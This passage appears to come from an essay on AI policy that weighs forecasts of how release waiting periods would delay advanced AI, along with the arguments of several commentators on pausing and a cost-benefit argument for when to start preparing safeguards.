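Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effect of waiting periods using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If companies waited 60 to 90 days after every small improvement, starting in January 2027, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126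 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates are not independent.

Gould and Bostock point out that these waits would gain less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. But if a four-month wait applied before the threshold and slowed progress by the full four months, it could still help a developer whose safeguards would otherwise be three months late, as in the table's last scenario.

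Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power used for AI research than block models at a capability threshold, but the first choice is to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

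### Is a rough rate enough to act on?

Some people conclude that because breakthroughs are unpredictable, a forecast of when AI will cross a threshold is worthless for safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he dismisses Anthropic's 14-day wait as slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the opposite conclusion about policy, because they object to basing burdensome restrictions on such uncertain forecasts. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't settle what to do, which also depends on whether developers have to show that a model is safe or governments have to show that it is dangerous.

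Sarma and colleagues argue that rough forecasts are still useful for deciding what to prepare. Investment and the growth of computing power are fairly reliable signs of the general direction, even if forecasts of specific years are not reliable. They object to the common argument that preparing too late could be far worse than preparing too early. Early rules, they say, have drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as favouring large companies or discouraging useful research, and the possibility of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution.

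A rough estimate of how often paradigm shifts occur can be enough to decide when to start on a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard will prevent the harm only if the developer starts now and a paradigm shift arrives within a year. Starting now is worthwhile if the harm, multiplied by the chance of a shift, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. At a 6% chance, the harm must be more than about 17 times the cost, and at 17%, about 6 times. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, starting now is worthwhile at either rate. If it would be ten times the cost, starting now is worthwhile only at the higher rate, so the decision depends on which inventions count as paradigm shifts.

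The range should be wider still because the lists are short. If only the transformer counts, the statistical uncertainty allows for an annual chance as low as 0.3%, and the harm would then have to be about 300 times the cost of preparing for it to justify that cost. A rough rate can therefore justify cheap preparations against very serious harm, such as hiring evaluators or rehearsing a restricted release. It provides much weaker support for an expensive measure like a long pause, unless the possible harm is as extreme as Häggström believes.
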